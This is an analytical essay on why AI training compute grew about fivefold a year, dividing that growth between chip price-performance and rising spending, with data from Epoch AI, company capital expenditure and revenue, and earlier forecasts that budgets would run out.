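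Epoch AI's November 2026 figure is the most relevant to AI companies, because it weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it and uses estimates of what they paid. Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. But performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips.

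Three years that end just after a jump are a weak basis for a long-run trend, but a longer comparison gives the same growth rate. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that started selling in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, which is also growth of 49% a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in the same month, gives a slower rate, with performance per dollar doubling roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s.

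### Lower precision and cheaper purchases

Some of these series leave out gains that AI companies got. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, switching from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores made the same chip about 8 times faster on average, and the H100 about 15 times faster. Gains that large would take seven to nine years at the 32-bit trend. Whether to count this switch in the trend is partly a matter of taste. Del Sozzo and colleagues count it, so their 16-bit speeds rise by 62% a year, while Epoch AI treats tensor cores separately and gets 36%.

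AI chips have already gained most of the speed they can get from using shorter numbers. They have gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones, and a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more. Epoch AI's November 2026 figure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles, so a chip that handles numbers half as long at twice the speed gets the same score.

Large buyers may also pay less than the list price. *GATE* took its H100 price of about $40,000 from 2023 press reports, whereas Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $30,000 that year and $26,000 in 2025. Even if the whole difference between $40,000 and $26,000 is a discount, it makes computing only about 1.5 times cheaper, and buyers can't gain the same saving again every year. Designing a chip in-house saves more. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e, priced at what Google pays its suppliers, gave about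 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300.

### What is left for spending

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 15,625-fold over six years. The table below starts with Epoch AI's 49% trend and adds every other gain at its most generous value, as if AI companies had none of it before the six years began.

| Gains included | Growth in compute per dollar | Growth left for spending |
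|---|---|---|
| Chips improve 49% a year | 11-fold | 1,400-fold |
| Also the H100's full gain from 16-bit tensor cores (15×) | 164-fold | 95-fold |
| Also a switch from Nvidia's chips to in-house ones (2.5×) | 410-fold | 38-fold |
| Also a rise from 20% to 70% of peak speed (3.5×) | 1,400-fold | 11-fold |

Even under the last row's far too generous assumptions, budgets would still have to grow elevenfold. The first row is much closer to the truth because Nvidia had been selling tensor cores since 2017, so developers already had much of the gain from them by 2020, and most developers never switched to chips of their own.

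*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* disagrees with the recent studies, arguing that they all cover too short a period. It fits a curve to more than a century of data and finds a current doubling time of 0.93 years, which keeps shrinking. It argues that each type of chip follows an S-curve, so studies of GPUs alone miss the jump to whatever replaces them, like the earlier jump from CPUs to GPUs. But even with a doubling time of 0.93 years, chips would have become only about 88 times more cost-effective in six years, and the remaining 180-fold increase would have to come from spending.

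Mistakes about chips were therefore small compared with mistakes about budgets. A forecaster who expected price-performance to double every 2.5 years, when it doubled every 1.7, would have underestimated compute about twofold after six years. One who assumed a constant budget would have underestimated it more than a thousandfold.

Moravec and Kurzweil were, if anything, too optimistic about chips. They projected that computing per dollar would double every year, which would have made computing about 33,000 times cheaper from 2006 to 2021. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's trend gives a 68-fold improvement over the same 15 years. The move to GPUs adds a factor of 25 and 16-bit tensor cores a factor of 8, for a total of about 14,000-fold. That is less than half of the projected gain, but surprisingly close for a trend drawn in the 1990s.

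## How fast training compute and spending grew

The estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year, much faster than chips improve, is fairly recent. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers published estimates of compute growth for the largest models that ranged from more than tenfold a year to almost none. A forecaster who looked up the trend instead of assuming Moore's law could have found a rate that was far too high or far too low.

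### How the estimate changed

The best-known early measurement is OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which covered 15 systems from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that played Go. Compute for the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, which is more than 11-fold growth a year. (The original post, which AI Impacts quotes, had 3.5 months and an 18-month Moore's law instead of the two-year one in the later version.)

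OpenAI attributed some of the growth to custom chips, but most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. The hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so spending on training was far from any absolute limit. The main premise of the compute-neglect account, that compute was growing mostly because budgets were, was therefore public in 2018.

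The growth rate OpenAI reported in 2018 didn't last. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, pointed out that the compute used in the largest training run had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, while OpenAI's trend implied about ten doublings. GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaGo Zero was an odd place to end a trend line because it learned by playing against itself, and most of its training compute went into simulating games. A trend line is too steep if it ends at AlphaGo Zero and too flat if it starts there, so OpenAI and Lyzhov could both describe the record correctly and still disagree about where training compute was heading.

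*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems released since 1952. Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010, close to Moore's law, and then every 5.7 months for ordinary models. From late 2015 the researchers also saw a separate group of very large models from big companies, whose training compute started at 100 to 1,000 times that of the rest but doubled only every 9.9 months. They chose its members by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold. Because the group had only 16 models, they thought its slower growth might be noise.

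(The trend before 2010 sits awkwardly with Moravec's recollection that AI programs were stuck at one MIPS for thirty years. But it rests on 19 systems in 58 years, and Moravec was describing the speed of the machines. Training compute also grows when somebody leaves a program running for longer.)

By May 2024 the same group, now working as Epoch AI, had three times as many estimates and a simpler definition of the frontier as models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Frontier compute by this definition grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to 2024. Their old threshold, applied to the same data, would have given 3.7-fold a year. Changing the cut-off from ten models to five or twenty makes almost no difference to the growth rate.

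Epoch AI also found that growth in training compute for frontier models slowed to 4.2-fold a year around 2018. One possible explanation is that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI wasn't confident in this explanation. The 4.2-fold figure leaves out AlphaGo Zero and a related program, and including them lowers it to 3.3-fold.

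Training compute for language models grew about 9.5-fold a year from mid-2017 to May 2024, faster than for AI models in general, perhaps because language models started small. For the largest language models, growth slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest models of any kind. The growth rate on Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard comes from a continuation of this series, which tracks the five largest language models at any time. Epoch AI gives it a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year.

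The table below extrapolates training compute at each rate from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Growth rate used | Growth per year | Compute it implies for GPT-4 (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyzhov, largest run, 2018–2021 | Under 1.3-fold | Under 6 × 10²³ | More than 35 times too low |
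| Moore's law, doubling every two years | 1.4-fold | 8 × 10²³ | 26 times too low |
| Sevilla and colleagues, very large models | 2.3-fold | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 times too low |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary models | 4.3-fold | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | About right |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | 5-fold | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 times too high |
| OpenAI, 2018 | 11.5-fold | 3 × 10²⁶ | 15 times too high |

Moore's law predicts the growth in training compute badly, and so does the most famous published alternative, the trend in OpenAI's 2018 post. That trend then stalled for three years, which was decent evidence that it had ended, but a forecast based on that conclusion would have been terrible. The growth rate for very large models in the best dataset of early 2022, the obvious one to use, was also too low.

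Epoch AI later checked what its data would have shown before GPT-3 came out. Training compute had been growing 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Extrapolating those rates puts GPT-4 between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and both figures are within roughly a factor of three of the estimate of its actual training compute. Simple extrapolation would have worked with a good dataset, but much of that dataset didn't exist in 2020, so some of what looks like neglect may be a lack of good measurements.

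### Estimating compute that nobody published

Companies rarely announce how many operations a training run took. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of models, describes how its staff estimate the missing figures.

If the developer has published the size of the model and of its training data, they count operations. For a standard language model the rule of thumb is:

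> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that the model reads. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter per token. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

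If the developer has described the hardware instead, researchers multiply the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed the run probably achieved. OpenAI reported that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. At 30% of the chip's peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second, that is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. When OpenAI tried both methods on AlexNet, the results were within about 8% of each other.

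Some developers publish neither. Epoch AI can still estimate their models' training compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models where both are known. When Epoch AI tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use a lot of extra compute when they answer. Newer models also tend to get better scores from the same training compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates how much they used.

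Estimates of training compute that use a model's capabilities as an input can't help test whether compute predicts capabilities, because the test would be circular. Epoch AI tells users of its database to exclude these estimates from such analyses.

Epoch AI's 90% intervals are wide, allowing for a factor of 3 either way in a "confident" estimate, 10 in a "likely" one and 31 in a "speculative" one. Its GPT-4 estimate is speculative because the figure comes from second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Taken literally, that margin is wide enough to cover the 26-fold miss in the Moore's law row of the table. But the miss is similar for Llama 3.1, whose size and amount of training data are published. Extending Moore's law from GPT-3 to July 2024, when Meta released the model, gives an estimate 30 times too low.

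Growth trends are also much less sensitive to error than single estimates. If the largest run at the end of a six-year series used only a third of the estimated compute, the growth rate would fall from 5-fold to 4.2-fold a year.

### How much of the growth was spending

A fair way to divide the credit between spending and chips is to take logarithms, which add where growth rates multiply. With Epoch AI's rates of 3.5-fold a year for training costs and 1.49-fold for chip performance per dollar, this gives:

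> spending's share = ln 3.5 ÷ (ln 3.5 + ln 1.49) = 1.25 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 76%

Put differently, chips alone would need about four years to deliver the growth that chips and spending together deliver in one.

But Epoch AI's chip figure covers only 2023 to 2025. If price-performance has doubled every 2.5 years since 2020, the rate found in the longer GPU study, costs must have risen 3.8-fold a year for compute to grow fivefold a year, and spending's share of that growth rises to 83%.

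An older study, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), found slower growth in costs. Across 41 models released up to the end of 2023, the cost of a frontier training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using cloud rental prices instead gave growth of 2.5-fold a year, although the estimated cost of each model was about twice as high. Google's chips may explain some of the difference from Epoch AI's newer figure, because Google designs them itself and doesn't sell them at a list price. Without the models trained on those chips, costs rose about threefold a year.

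Cottier and colleagues counted only electricity and the value the hardware lost during a training run. They assumed a chip loses about 28% of its value each year as better ones come out, so a three-month run on new chips uses up about 8% of their purchase price. GPT-4 cost $40 million by this measure, but buying the hardware cost about $800 million.

A developer needs access to hardware worth 20 times the cost of the training run, but can then use the same hardware to train other models or serve customers. The gap between the hardware's value and the run's cost is easy to overlook when judging what a company can afford.

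Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027 if costs grew 2.4-fold a year. The same calculation with 3.5-fold annual growth gives almost $5 billion.

Despite these disagreements, the studies attribute growth in training compute to spending and hardware in roughly the same proportions. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind use rounder numbers for the last decade, with investment growing 2.5-fold and hardware improving 1.5-fold a year.

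| Figures from | Growth in spending per year | Growth in compute per dollar | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | 3.5-fold | 1.49-fold | 76% |
| Cottier and colleagues, all models | 2.4-fold | 1.38-fold (assumed) | 73% |
| Cottier and colleagues, without Google's chips | 3.0-fold | 1.38-fold (assumed) | 77% |
| Genewein and colleagues | 2.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 69% |

These figures are not fully independent, because Cottier and colleagues calculated costs by multiplying estimated chip-hours by prices, so any error in the chip-hours carries over to the cost. Outsiders almost never see what a company paid for a training run.

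Companies' total spending on compute provides a separate check on the growth in training costs, though it includes the cost of serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a November 2026 list of its research, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The cost of the largest training runs grew 3.5-fold a year, which is between the two companies' rates.

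### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

The same growth can be divided by what developers physically did. In logarithms, Epoch AI's breakdown of frontier runs since 2018 credits extra chips (1.69-fold a year) with about 40% of the growth, longer runs (1.53-fold) with a third and faster chips (1.41-fold) with the remaining quarter or so. (The three rates multiply to 3.6, a bit short of the 4.2-fold growth in compute over the same period, because Epoch AI doesn't have all three numbers for every model.)

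Developers also seem to have got slightly better at keeping their chips busy, by about 10% a year, but only 22 models have usable data on this.

Extra chips and longer runs both cost money, so this split attributes about 73% of the growth in compute to spending, in line with the others. The true share is probably higher, because faster chips usually cost more than the ones they replace. If chip prices rose 15% a year, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, part of the gain in speed came from spending more per chip, and spending's share rises to about 84%.

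Run length is different from the other two parts because it has a natural limit. A developer who wants to release a model on a certain date can start early and train for a long time, or wait and start with better chips and methods. Suppose chips and methods improve at a combined continuous rate g, and the run lasts L years. The effective compute it has accumulated by the release date is then proportional to:

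> L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run is L = 1/g, where g is the combined yearly growth rate of chip cost-effectiveness and algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI assumes that chips become 1.35 times more cost-effective each year and algorithms three times more efficient, so g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 ≈ 1.4, and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A developer who trains for longer could have got a better model by starting later.

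Training runs for frontier language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. At that pace, they would reach the limit on useful run length around May 2027, although Epoch AI's 90% interval is August 2025 to September 2029. Faster algorithmic progress would lower the limit. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the best run would last less than six months.

Once training runs stop getting longer, growth in compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster, which they might do by, for instance, joining several data centres together. A forecaster trying to correct for past underestimates could easily overestimate compute by extending the fivefold trend to 2030 without checking what caused it.

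### The largest runs of 2026

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, still had the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 24 times as much as GPT-4. Grok 3, from earlier that year, took about 4.6 × 10²⁶. Estimates for competitors' models are much less certain. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, also from 2025, at 1.5 × 10²⁶ but labels that figure speculative, with a likely range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶.

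Someone has probably trained a larger model since Grok 4, but the leading companies don't publish their training compute. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record up to 12 August 2026 for 62 selected AI systems. All 35 open systems had estimates of training compute, but 19 of the 27 closed systems, whose developers keep the model itself private, had none. The 19 included every closed system in the sample released in 2026.

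Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis, so 19 out of 27 isn't an estimate for the whole industry. Which figures are missing depends on the company and the year, so a trend fitted to the remaining models increasingly describes developers who publish their numbers, many of whom aren't at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also notes that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. These gaps seriously weaken any claim that compute is still growing fivefold a year. They matter much less for judging forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 about the next few years, because the data for those years are better.

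Each company's total computing capacity provides some indirect evidence. OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres could draw: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to the equivalent of about 100,000, 390,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly fourfold growth a year. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If OpenAI had used a fifth of its end-of-2025 capacity for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, the run would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The one-fifth is a guess, but the calculation shows that OpenAI had ample capacity for a run more than twice the size of Grok 4's.

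A company's computing capacity can grow faster than its largest training run. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs. A forecaster who correctly predicted the size of every final run would still have missed most of that research compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies run these experiments to find out which training methods work before committing to a long and costly run. Grok 4, which trained on more data than any earlier model, may show why they do this. Evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, and some people suspect that xAI's methods were behind those of its rivals.

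## How progress attracted investment and investment sped progress

Spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute. One reason companies kept raising their budgets is that each generation of models helped to pay for the next. When a laboratory releases an impressive model, investors, managers and customers raise their estimates of what AI will be worth, which brings in investment and revenue. The laboratory and its suppliers spend this money on chips and data centres, and researchers use the new hardware for more experiments and a larger training run, which leads to the next impressive model. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls this the "compute feedback loop".

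How long each cycle of progress and investment takes depends on where the hardware comes from. In May 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months to put newly delivered chips to work, according to Epoch AI. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. A laboratory that rents existing capacity can therefore respond to a success within months, while the largest data centres that opened in 2026 were built because of what companies believed in 2024.

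### From AlexNet to GPT-3

This cycle of progress and investment started cheaply in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet in under a week on two gaming graphics cards. It misclassified 15.3% of the images in a well-known competition, against 26.2% for the runner-up. That December the three auctioned their new company, which had no products. Google beat Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind with a bid of $44 million, as Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* (2021).

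Google soon needed more hardware. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi et al., 2017) reports that Google's engineers did a calculation in 2013 showing that the company would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks recognizing the speech. In response, Google designed the Tensor Processing Unit, a chip it put into service in 2015. By 2017 DeepMind, which Google had since bought, was using these chips to play the games from which AlphaGo Zero learned.

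Google could pay for all this out of its advertising profits, but OpenAI had no such business. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July and built it a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Microsoft's hardware and released it in 2020. According to You and Bye, GPT-3 earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year, so it would have needed more than a decade to bring in what Microsoft had invested.

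In 2020, investment in language models depended on expectations about them rather than on their current revenue. A forecaster who looked only at that revenue would have had little reason to expect larger budgets. But Microsoft made about $44 billion in profit that year, so it could pay for a training run many times larger than GPT-3's if it believed in scaling.

### ChatGPT and the chip orders of 2023

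OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised the company's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) to $1 billion in 2023, which You and Bye describe as more than tenfold growth. In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more in OpenAI.

Demand for Nvidia's chips rose suddenly in 2023. In May, the company forecast $11 billion of revenue for the following quarter, when stock analysts had expected about $7 billion. Actual revenue was $13.5 billion, almost twice the analysts' estimate. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold over the year, according to Epoch AI, and then grew by about 70% a year. The total computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

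But the total budgets of the biggest buyers did not rise in 2023. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports the capital expenditure of the five US companies that build most AI infrastructure, meaning their spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips.

| Capital expenditure, $ billions | Amazon | Alphabet (Google) | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
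|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast in June) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

These totals include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. The most likely explanation for the flat total is that companies bought AI chips with money they would otherwise have spent on other things, while smaller buyers also placed orders. Companies could therefore spend more on AI than the size of their existing budgets suggested. Anyone who judged the boom by total capital expenditure would have seen nothing unusual until 2024.

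The dates also limit how much of the growth in training compute ChatGPT can explain. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, so revenue from ChatGPT can't have paid for that training. Training compute for the largest language models was already growing about fivefold a year by then, and it continued at roughly that rate afterwards. Chip sales and revenue clearly rose in response to ChatGPT, but any effect on the size of the largest training runs is hard to see.

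Leading laboratories could raise their training compute much faster than the industry as a whole because they started with a small share of its compute. Epoch AI estimates that even at the end of 2025, OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. ChatGPT's success probably did more to sustain growth after 2023 than to start it. Forecasters looking a year or two ahead in 2021 and 2022 needed to anticipate how Microsoft and Google would use money they already had.

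### The build-out of 2025 and 2026

The five firms' capital expenditure rose 69% in 2025 to $381 billion, and in June 2026 Wachter and Wachter expected it to roughly double in 2026. The companies have since raised their plans. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the total October guidance of the four largest, without Oracle, at $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026, compared with $690 billion for the same four in the June forecast. If Oracle spends the $65 billion forecast for it, the five will spend roughly $795 billion.

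The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, because they have told investors to expect significant further increases.

Spending growth also fits the chip figures well. If spending rises 69% and each dollar buys 49% more performance, new computing capacity grows 2.5-fold, which is the rate Epoch AI measures. (Not all the spending goes on chips, so the match is partly luck.)

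Revenue grew even faster than spending. According to Epoch AI, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 and $30.4 billion a year later. Revenue thus grew 4.8-fold, to almost double what the median participant in a survey of AI forecasters had expected. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion, by You and Bye's count.

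The two companies count sales differently, so adding their revenues takes some care. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use Claude, Anthropic's AI, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. In October 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's figure at $50 billion by its own method and $70 billion by a method closer to Anthropic's. Anthropic's figure had reached about $81 billion by the end of that month, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). Together, the two were therefore earning roughly $130 billion to $150 billion a year, more than four times what all three companies earned at the end of 2025.

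Anthropic's growth slowed in the autumn. Its annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, but rose only about 25% between the end of July and the end of October, from a reported $65 billion to $81 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, and attributes the slowdown partly to competitors' models having improved relative to Claude. If so, some of the revenue Anthropic would otherwise have earned went to OpenAI, where it still pays for compute.

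Anthropic has put its growing revenue toward more computing power. In the last quarter of 2025, it took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that by the second quarter of 2026 it had $11.6 billion of revenue against $5.6 billion of compute costs. The company then signed contracts for far more compute rather than keep the difference. Tully counts $630 billion of these deals in the October prospectus, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. EconoTimes describes a later filing with $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing.

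About half of that sum falls due by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was still below that when it made the commitments, so the company is relying on future growth. Investors are providing some of the money in the meantime. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

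Cloud companies in turn build relying on these promises. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on OpenAI's commitment to use two gigawatts of Amazon's AI chips and Anthropic's commitment to use five. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

### How fast returns have to grow

Scaling laws suggest that capability, as benchmarks measure it, rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute:

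> capability = a + b × log(effective compute)

Under this formula, each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute by the same number. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities fits the pattern loosely, since the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024 while training compute has grown fivefold a year. (Models without the "reasoning" training introduced that month gained only 6 points a year, so b is not really a constant. Better methods can change it.)

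Costs therefore grow exponentially, and the loop can pay for itself only if revenue does too. If each step in capability added a fixed amount of yearly revenue, such as $10 billion, a laboratory would soon be unable to afford the next step.

The cost of the largest training run grows about 3.5-fold a year. If a laboratory starts by spending a tenth of its revenue on its largest run, and revenue grows G-fold a year, the share after t years is:

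> share of revenue = 0.1 × (3.5 ÷ G)^t

If the laboratory's revenue keeps growing 4.8-fold a year, as it did in 2025, the training run becomes more affordable each year. If revenue triples each year, the run's cost takes up all of it after 15 years, by which time other limits would already matter. If revenue doubles each year, which would still be extraordinary for a company of this size, that happens after about four years, and at 50% annual growth it happens in less than three.

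Algorithmic progress makes the condition easier to meet because it raises capability without a larger training run. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example, revenue must grow at least as fast as effective compute raised to the power of 0.46, or roughly its square root. In 2025, the actual exponent was about 0.58. However, that figure attributes all the revenue growth to new models, when some of it came from people who were only just discovering older ones. You and Bye think such diffusion slows after a few years, whereas progress could keep adding revenue for as long as it lasts.

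Investors can keep the loop going for a while when revenue falls short, as they did for GPT-3, because they look at expected future returns. The condition therefore applies to their expectations. But the returns they expect still have to grow at a similar rate, and those expectations become harder to sustain as the sums get bigger. Microsoft could have lost its first billion dollars in OpenAI without much trouble, but no investor could lose a trillion so easily.

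GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, applies the same loop to a whole economy. Spending on chips and on hardware and software research produces effective compute, which determines what share of work AI can do. Automation raises output, part of which funds more investment. Investment in the model follows the path that is best for consumers in the long run, given a penalty for building too quickly.

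In GATE's basic version, whoever decides how much to invest knows from the start how much effective compute is needed for automation and how valuable automation will be. Investment can therefore surge before any impressive product exists. The model's default settings produce far more investment than companies have made. Its assumptions about automation may be too generous, or real investors might spend that much if they were sure of the returns. In the second case, ChatGPT may have mattered because it made them a little surer. GATE can show how much investment would be worthwhile, but it doesn't explain why the money came in 2023 rather than 2020.

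Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction, from investment to the returns that companies must expect. In their model, a company's optimal amount of capital is proportional to its productivity, so a jump in investment reveals the jump in productivity that the company expects. They find that the spending projected for 2027 makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. This assumes that companies are investing sensibly. If they are overbuilding for fear of falling behind, 2.7 overestimates the rise they expect.

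### Forecasters who expected the money to run out

Several researchers knew that training compute was growing much faster than Moore's law and argued that it couldn't continue.

In *Interpreting AI Compute Trends* (AI Impacts, 2018), Ryan Carey started from OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing more than elevenfold a year. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million and calculated that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the size of Amazon's or Google's annual research and development budget, and the trend would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the same share it had spent on the Manhattan Project, and the trend would reach that level in five or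 six years. Much cheaper specialized hardware could extend the trend by another three or four years.

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Neil Thompson and colleagues (2020) studied how much computing power it had taken to improve results on several benchmarks. They concluded that progress along the same lines was becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable. They extrapolated that cutting the error rate on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, from 11.5% to 5% would take about 10²⁸ FLOP and cost around $100 billion.

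In January 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University published *AI and Compute*, named after OpenAI's post. They calculated that if the growth in training compute that OpenAI had reported continued, by around 2026 training the largest model would cost as much as annual US GDP. They thought the trend could last a few more years at most and might already be slowing.

Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that training compute would stop growing elevenfold a year. But companies had not run out of money when that pace ended around 2018, because the largest training run then cost about a two-thousandth of Carey's ceiling for private spending. Growth then settled at about fivefold a year. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months after Lohn and Musser's paper came out, using about 70 times as much compute as it had for GPT-3.

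At the slower rate, spending also takes much longer to reach the ceilings. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year from the $40 million that GPT-4's training run cost, the largest run reaches Carey's $20 billion in early 2028, about six years later than he calculated. Carey calculated a limit on how long one particular trend could last, which is little guide to the growth that would follow. Growth could slow from 11-fold a year without falling all the way to the 1.4-fold of Moore's law.

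The limits on spending also rose. Google plans capital expenditure of about $200 billion for 2026, ten times the research budget that Carey used as a limit. The comparison is rough, because that money pays for far more than one training run. In the third quarter of 2026, four companies together spent more than twice the $100 billion that Thompson and colleagues had warned about. Their figure of 10²⁸ FLOP is about 20 times what xAI used for Grok 4, and a training run would reach it in 2027 if compute grew fivefold a year.

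But nobody has spent that much on recognizing images. Researchers got the ImageNet error rate down to about 9% by 2022 and then mostly lost interest. Thompson and colleagues correctly predicted that better results would require enormously more compute, and that the cost would push researchers towards more efficient methods. They didn't foresee that companies would find another use for large networks that was worth paying for.

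All three papers compared future costs with budgets, or with an economy, that AI had not yet changed. That was a reasonable way to find out when a trend becomes absurd, but it predicts spending poorly if AI's success leads to larger budgets.

### Other reasons companies spent

Companies invested in AI partly because models were improving, but from early on some also feared falling behind rivals. In June 2019, a month before Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to the chief executive that he was "very, very worried" about how far ahead Google was in large-scale machine learning. The email, which became public during a US antitrust case against Google, suggests that GPT-2 was at most part of the reason for the deal.

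Competition still depends on results, though. Scott was worried because Google had trained language models that Microsoft struggled to reproduce. One company's success led another to raise its budget, and the loop between progress and investment is stronger when laboratories respond to their rivals' models as well as their own. Responding to rivals may also lead companies to spend more than the returns justify.

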